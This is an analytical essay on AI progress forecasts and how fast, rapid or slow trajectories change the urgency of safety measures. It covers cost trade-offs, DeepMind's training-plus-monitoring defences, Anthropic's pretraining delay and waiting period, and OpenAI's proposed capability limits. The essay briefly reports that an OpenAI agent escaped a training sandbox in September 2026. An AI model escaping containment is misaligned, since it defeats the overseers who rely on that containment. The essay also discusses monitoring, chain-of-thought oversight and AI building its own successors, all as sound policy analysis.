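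Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. Todd suggests when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is much harsher. By September 2026 it had settled five famous public predictions and judged only one correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

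One of the four misses was Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code by September 2026, so the prediction came true late and at a company unusually enthusiastic about AI. Another was Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Predictions this vague can be graded differently by different people. *AI 2027* had similarly said that AI would function "more like employees" that year, and its authors graded the passage containing that line as fairly accurate.

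Five predictions are far too few to establish a success rate, especially since the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones. Todd's comparison is broader, but he was grading some of his own forecasts and had already argued for short timelines.

### How much weight opinion deserves

Forecasts of powerful AI help company leaders raise money, which is a good reason to discount what they say. Sarma and colleagues add that investment isn't independent support for such forecasts, because the companies spending the most also tend to make the boldest claims. But these leaders see unreleased models months before anyone else. Their recent record suggests that outsiders should assume somewhat later dates than the leaders give, but not ignore their forecasts.

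Independent experts have their own biases. People who expect little from AI rarely choose to study it, so surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent optimists. Experts can also misjudge technology they use themselves. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

More discussion may not produce agreement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists spent months exchanging arguments about AI's dangers and still disagreed substantially. Even people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, according to Sarma and colleagues.

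Surveys also go out of date quickly. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues relied on Grace's 2023 results as the most recent large expert survey, although its respondents had answered before reasoning models existed. AI is advancing so fast that an opinion from before the mathematical results of autumn 2026 needs new justification. The 76% in the AAAI survey is particularly hard to use now, because nobody knows how many of those respondents have since changed their minds, as Patel did.

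Forecasters' recent errors were mostly underestimates of AI's test scores and revenue. But Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. The AI100 panel likewise found that AI is "not yet paying its way". A forecaster who underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics could still be right about how long it will take to change most jobs, or about whether it needs a breakthrough to learn to do them.

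## How each trajectory changes the urgency of safety measures

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will reach human level, but governments and AI companies have to decide on safety measures before that disagreement is resolved. These include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft, and training models to behave as their developers intend. Many take years to develop, so a measure that would be ready early on one trajectory could come too late on another.

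### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* calls the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma". Early measures, based on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary. But if governments wait for strong evidence, a sudden leap in AI's abilities could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk. Cheating with AI in education, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year.

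Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build, and the danger it protects against will arrive in two, six or twenty years. A government can start building now or wait two years for evidence first. The government is exposed in any year when the danger exists but the safeguard isn't ready, and the safeguard is idle in any year when it is ready but the danger hasn't arrived.

| Danger arrives in | Start now: years exposed | Start now: years idle | Wait: years exposed | Wait: years idle |
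|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 years | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 years | 0 | 17 | 0 | 15 |

Waiting to adopt safety measures increases exposure to the danger only if the danger arrives within five years. If it arrives in two years, even a government that starts now will have its measures in place a year too late.

To compare exposure with wasted money, suppose that a finished safeguard costs $20 million a year to maintain and that after two years the government learns exactly when the danger will arrive. If the danger is still far off, a government that waited can finish the safeguard just in time. A government that started at once pays to maintain an idle safeguard, which costs $60 million over three years or $340 million over seventeen, an average of $200 million if both cases are equally likely.

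If each year of exposure causes $1 billion of damage, waiting costs an extra $2 billion in the two-year case. Starting now is then better if the two-year case is more than about 9% likely, because 0.09 × $2 billion roughly equals 0.91 × $200 million. At $100 million of damage a year the threshold is 50%, and at $10 billion it is about 1%. Two governments that accept the same forecast of AI progress could therefore reasonably make opposite decisions if they expect different amounts of damage.

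A government can often avoid choosing between the extremes by building in stages. Suppose a project needs two years of design work, at $10 million a year, and then a year of construction. The government can pay for the design now and build only if the evidence then suggests the danger is close. If the danger arrives in two years, the government is exposed for one year, just as if it had committed to the whole project at the start. If the danger is far away, the government has spent only $20 million early.

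Companies and governments are developing frameworks that could ease the dilemma in a similar way. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some frameworks require specific measures when new evidence of a risk appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. Under the second kind, a developer that lacks this evidence must delay the release, so the public is not exposed to the model's risks in the meantime.

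The example assumes that evidence arrives before the danger, which is doubtful if progress is extremely rapid. In the two-year case, the two arrive together. Governments may also see the evidence late, because companies often share little about their models before release.

### Why slow progress can still be dangerous

The three dates correspond roughly to extremely rapid, rapid and slow progress. Some dangers are close even on a slow trajectory because they need no further progress. Criminals can already use AI to clone a voice for fraud or to help them break into computers, so safeguards against these dangers are urgent at any pace of progress.

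Progress could also be slow because AI needs a breakthrough, in which case the danger might arrive whenever somebody has the right idea. Suppose such ideas come at random, once every ten years on average, and the danger follows immediately. The chance that it arrives within two years is then 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. Waiting two years to start the three-year project would add about eight months of exposure on average.

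Waiting would also teach the government very little. If breakthroughs come at random, two years without one wouldn't show whether the next is close. Waiting is more informative when danger grows with something researchers can track, such as the length of tasks AI can complete. So the sceptics' view that AI needs a breakthrough is a weaker argument for waiting than it appears.

### What each trajectory makes urgent

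Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Applied to the three trajectories, their reasoning leads roughly to the following priorities:

| Trajectory | Most urgent measures | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Fixing unreliable or biased products, adjusting education and training as jobs change | Today's kind of AI stays in use for years, and its effects appear gradually |
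| Rapid | Testing for dangerous abilities before release, stronger protection of model weights, expanding unemployment insurance | Dangerous abilities could arrive within a few years, about as long as new laws and agencies take |
| Extremely rapid | Limits on using new models for AI research, oversight of unreleased models, plans for stopping a training run | A company could go through several generations of models before a new law takes effect |
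| All three | Technical experts in government, independent evaluators, tracking of AI's abilities, international forums, safety research | They help governments and developers respond to whatever happens |

How early a safety measure is needed depends on the harm. Sarma and colleagues think measures against the most dangerous abilities should be based on the shorter of the plausible timelines. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so evaluators need access before its release. Governments can adjust labour policy as job losses and wage changes appear, but they need years to expand unemployment insurance and retraining, so they have to prepare these before many people lose their jobs.

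The measures in the last row are the easiest to defend because governments can benefit from them without predicting AI's future. Sarma and colleagues think these measures would remain useful even if AI came to rely on a fundamentally different method. An agency that already has skilled evaluators can learn to test a new kind of system much faster than one that has to hire them first.

A measure that would help on every trajectory can still arrive too late on the fastest one. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their recommended preparations might not be ready if the shortest credible forecasts are right. They recommend starting immediately and prioritizing what governments can do quickly. For example, a government could give existing specialists access to unreleased models within months, while training new specialists takes years.

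### Triggers for reassessment

Governments can plan for one trajectory and decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone who expects slow progress should reconsider if AI either independently completes software projects lasting several weeks or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

As of December 2026, the first has arguably happened, because AI translated Bun, a job that would have taken a programmer about two years. It's less clear how much people guided the work, or how often AI would succeed at projects of that size. The second probably hasn't happened, since Anthropic estimates that Claude led only about a quarter of the company's research in August. But that share was rising fast enough that a government needing a year to respond shouldn't wait for it to reach 50%.

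Sarma and colleagues also list five areas to watch: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic effects, investment in compute, and abilities that matter for national security. In early 2026, they judged leading models to be well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath. By November, models had scored over 90% on both. But the indicators are mixed, because AI's effects on the wider economy remain small.

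They warn against letting any indicator automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, but no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about their significance once AI crosses them. These are good reasons to let officials use their judgement, but an indicator with no planned response is easy to ignore. A reasonable compromise would be to commit in advance to a review by a certain date and leave its outcome open.

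Reviews also have to be frequent enough to keep up with progress. Sarma and colleagues consider annual assessments too slow if transformative abilities could arrive in the late 2020s. The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from about 8% in July 2026 to 81% by November, so a report written in July would have been out of date within months.

### The case against acting early

Early action can leave some evaluators idle, but the more serious risk is that badly designed rules can do lasting damage. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance costs that large companies can afford and start-ups can't, obstacles to open-source development, and restrictions that prevent people from using AI for defence. Rules can also discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. These harms are easy to underestimate because they are spread out and slow to appear.

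The argument that it is better to be too early than too late can also justify almost any project, including ones that compete for the same money. In the invented example, if each year of exposure causes $1 trillion of damage, starting now is worthwhile even when the two-year case has only a 0.01% probability.

Uncertainty about whether a measure works is a better reason to wait. If the safeguard has only a one-in-ten chance of stopping the damage, then at $1 billion a year the probability needed to justify starting now rises from 9% to 50%. Many safeguards for advanced AI are this uncertain, because nobody has yet been able to test them on the systems they are meant to control.

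Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against drastic early measures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. New AI methods must be turned into products, and organisations must then learn to use them, which takes longest where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that society therefore has time to notice problems and respond, as it did with earlier technologies.

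"AI as Normal Technology" argues for resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent harm from spreading and to recover from it. For example, a model that drafts a persuasive email often can't distinguish a marketer from a criminal, so email filters may stop fraud more effectively than restrictions on the model. The paper opposes restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies, because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone.

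Their argument is strongest for harms that depend on widespread adoption, such as mass unemployment, but it also applies to some kinds of misuse. Sarma and colleagues cite the essay when they point out that a new ability might not give attackers an advantage, because attackers still face practical barriers. For example, someone who knows how to make a pathogen still needs the laboratory, materials and skill to do it.

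It is weaker where harm doesn't depend on slow-moving organisations. A hacker can start using a new model the day it comes out. AI companies adopt their own models even sooner, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. A feedback loop in AI research could therefore begin before most of the economy had adopted the new models. An AI can also cause trouble before release. In September 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent escaped a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it.

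Narayanan and Kapoor also support gathering more evidence and preparing for several possibilities, much like RAND's measures for all trajectories. The main disagreement is over restrictions that make sense only if powerful AI is close and hard to control. Because mistakes about these restrictions would do the most harm, it's fair to ask for stronger evidence before adopting them than before hiring evaluators.

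### Whether safety work survives a change of method

Researchers can run experiments only on AI that exists, so most technical safety work concerns today's models. If further progress requires a breakthrough, some of that work may not apply to the systems that result.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind state several assumptions behind the company's plans, including that developers will stay within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future and that AI's abilities will improve without large jumps relative to the compute and research effort that go into it. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if those inputs grew quickly.

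Shah and colleagues consider very capable AI plausible by 2030, so they want measures that developers could add to their existing training process at short notice. They propose two lines of defence against AI deliberately acting against its developer's wishes. Developers would train the model to behave well, using AI to help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone. They would also monitor the model and limit its access to other systems, in case the training failed.

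Planning safety measures around current AI methods is sensible even for someone who doubts that progress will continue to come from them. If current methods lead to dangerous AI soon, developers will need safeguards designed for those methods. If dangerous AI requires a breakthrough that takes decades, researchers will probably have time to develop other safeguards. The plan is least effective if a breakthrough comes soon and works very differently from current methods.

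Some safety techniques would carry over to a new architecture better than others. In adversarial training, researchers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to respond properly. They could do this with almost any system that learns from examples. Interpretability research, the study of how a model works internally, is more closely tied to particular networks. The *International AI Safety Report* describes methods that find patterns inside a network corresponding to ideas such as errors in computer code. Researchers would have to map these patterns again for a new architecture, though they might be able to reuse some of the methods.

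Some forms of oversight depend on AI using human language. In one approach, an AI debates with itself, and a person uses the arguments to decide which answer is right. In early experiments, these debates helped people judge difficult questions, but the improvement carried over into training only on a simple reading task. A new kind of AI could still debate if it could explain itself in words. But people could no longer check a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions if the model stopped reasoning in text.

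Even a moderate change could weaken important safeguards. Continual learning, the best candidate for a missing breakthrough, would let a model keep changing after release. Evaluators now rely on a model's weights staying fixed after testing. If the weights changed during use, a model that passed every test in January could have different abilities by June, and copies used by different companies could develop differently. Evaluators would need to keep testing models after release.

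A breakthrough could also make AI safer. Some researchers are working on "safe by design" systems, which would combine a description of unacceptable outcomes, a model of how the world works and a program that checks every proposed action against both. If this approach worked, it could offer mathematical guarantees where developers now rely on spot checks. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that nobody has yet demonstrated useful guarantees like these for general-purpose AI.

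Safety measures that don't depend on a model's internals carry over best to new methods. A secure data centre protects the weights of any network. Governments can use the same experts, reporting rules and legal powers whether a developer trains transformers or something else, as long as the law doesn't define dangerous AI by features of one method.

### A sudden breakthrough on existing hardware

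Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the worst case for current safety work is also the likely one. In his two-part essay *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that superintelligence will come from a more brain-like method, not from language models. "Foom" is slang for an extremely fast rise from modest abilities to superintelligence.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. People learn to do science and run companies using far less data than a language model needs, so there must be an algorithm that makes this possible. Byrnes thinks its core is fairly simple and that nobody has found it yet. Early versions may look unimpressive. Once they start to show promise, Byrnes suggests that as little as 0 to 30 person-years of further research, at most a year's work for a team of 30, might produce superintelligence.

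The new method could also spread quickly because the hardware would already exist. If one human-level system needed ten H100 chips (an invented figure), Meta's Hyperion site could run 370,000 systems at its planned capacity, which is equivalent to 3.7 million H100s. A long delay before the breakthrough could make the jump larger. If progress with current methods stopped but the world's AI computing capacity doubled each year, that capacity would be 32 times as large when a breakthrough came five years later.

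This scenario combines a sceptical view of today's AI with very little warning. Test scores for language models might flatten, and governments might relax, shortly before a different system overtook language models. A rule that applied only to very large training runs could miss a small team whose method needed little compute.

It could also make alignment harder. In the second part of the essay, Byrnes argues that language models owe much of their reasonable behaviour to pretraining, in which they learn to imitate what people write. A brain-like system would learn mainly through reinforcement learning and might not have this tendency. Its developers would have to design its motivations much more deliberately, and the usual methods for training chatbots might not help.

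The history of AI gives mixed support for such a jump. The transformer took years of development and scaling to produce today's models, whereas reasoning training spread within months. The success of small networks trained from scratch on Chollet's puzzles also makes it more plausible that much more efficient methods exist.

The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that researchers will find the method soon or need only a few person-years to turn it into superintelligence. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to tune the brain. Even so, Byrnes's scenario is a good reason for some safety researchers to work on systems that don't resemble language models. A small programme would cost little, and starting one after the breakthrough would be too late.

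### Anthropic's training delay

In autumn 2026, the leading AI companies began to slow some of their own work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states developing advanced AI first. But he thinks companies must slow down enough to get through the current stage safely.

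*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

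*Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much smaller figure. The AI Futures Project's model estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is probably this small mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods while the training run waits, so the run may produce a better model when it starts.

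Amodei's figure is for when the next model will begin training, and Lifland's is for when AI will become dangerous. Neither measures how much safer the model will be. If Anthropic fixes a serious weakness in its security during those six weeks, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous abilities arrive only two days later. Otherwise, it will have achieved very little.

Outsiders can't easily check this. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Amodei wants the law to require independent evaluators inside the company, who could help answer such questions.

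Delaying pretraining makes sense only if progress with current methods is at least rapid. If progress were slow, the next model would be only a little more dangerous than the last, and Anthropic could improve its security without postponing anything. The delay also matters less if most new abilities come from other kinds of training.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's other new measure addresses the extremely rapid trajectory. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into more capable models. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, to prevent AI from building its successors without people understanding or intervening.

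A waiting period slows the feedback loop in AI research and gives people time to test a model before it helps build the next one. It would make little difference on a slow trajectory, where new models contribute less to research, and it would not delay a breakthrough that came from people or an older model.

Lifland estimates how much two milestones would move if companies kept the waiting period throughout a rapid acceleration:

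| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain estimates. The estimates for the longer period assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small model improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The delays are still fairly short, presumably because most work can continue with the previous model while researchers wait.

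By this measure, a permanent 14-day wait would do more than a single six-week delay in pretraining, because it would affect every generation of models. This comparison depends on a model in which AI's contribution to AI research is a major cause of future progress. If Naam is right that the feedback loop is weak, a waiting period would gain less time, but it would also be less necessary.

Lifland welcomes both measures but considers them far too small. Amodei believes the risks can become "very small" with the right choices. Lifland thinks reducing them that much would take many years of slower development, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States couldn't slow down for years on its own without losing its lead. Lifland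 therefore wants companies to pause research into more capable AI as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

The choice between a short domestic slowdown and an international agreement depends on how long researchers need to learn to control superintelligent AI. Nobody has good evidence on whether that will take a few more months or a decade. If it takes a few months, a domestic slowdown could be enough. If it takes a decade, a 90-day wait would barely help, and only an international agreement could provide enough time.

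Lifland also favours limits on the compute that companies use for AI research. Such limits would work best if researchers need large experiments to make progress, as many past improvements suggest. They would be less effective against the kind of breakthrough Byrnes expects, which a small team might reach with few chips.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI wants companies to agree on how capable AI may become. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The first threshold would depend on whether people could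 still monitor what models do.

Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. They say OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after the September sandbox escape, and that this hurt its competitiveness. Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Without those details, their proposal is more a starting point for negotiations than a working safeguard.

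OpenAI proposes measuring a model's capability by its perplexity, which rises and falls with pretraining loss. Pachocki hopes that companies can use perplexity to compare models and set common safety standards, and he published OpenAI's own results even though competitors can see from them where the company stands. One advantage of limiting perplexity is that the limit would still apply as algorithms become more efficient, whereas a fixed limit on training compute gradually stops working. This is because perplexity depends on how well the model predicts, however it learned to do so.

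Perplexity doesn't measure abilities that come from later training, as Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 shows. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Such a limit could make AI less safe without making it much less capable. An agreement would also need a common test, run by somebody independent, to replace each company's private one.

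The proposal assumes that progress will keep coming mainly from pretraining, as it would on a rapid trajectory driven by scaling and refinement. It could also cover some breakthroughs, as long as they made models better at predicting text. It would probably miss a brain-like system that learned by trial and error, because such a system might be extremely capable but poor at predicting text.

Pachocki is also preparing for faster progress. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a warning that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in model training as early as 2027. If so, companies have very little time to agree on a test, choose the first limit and decide who enforces it. They could start by running a common test on their existing models before agreeing on a limit.
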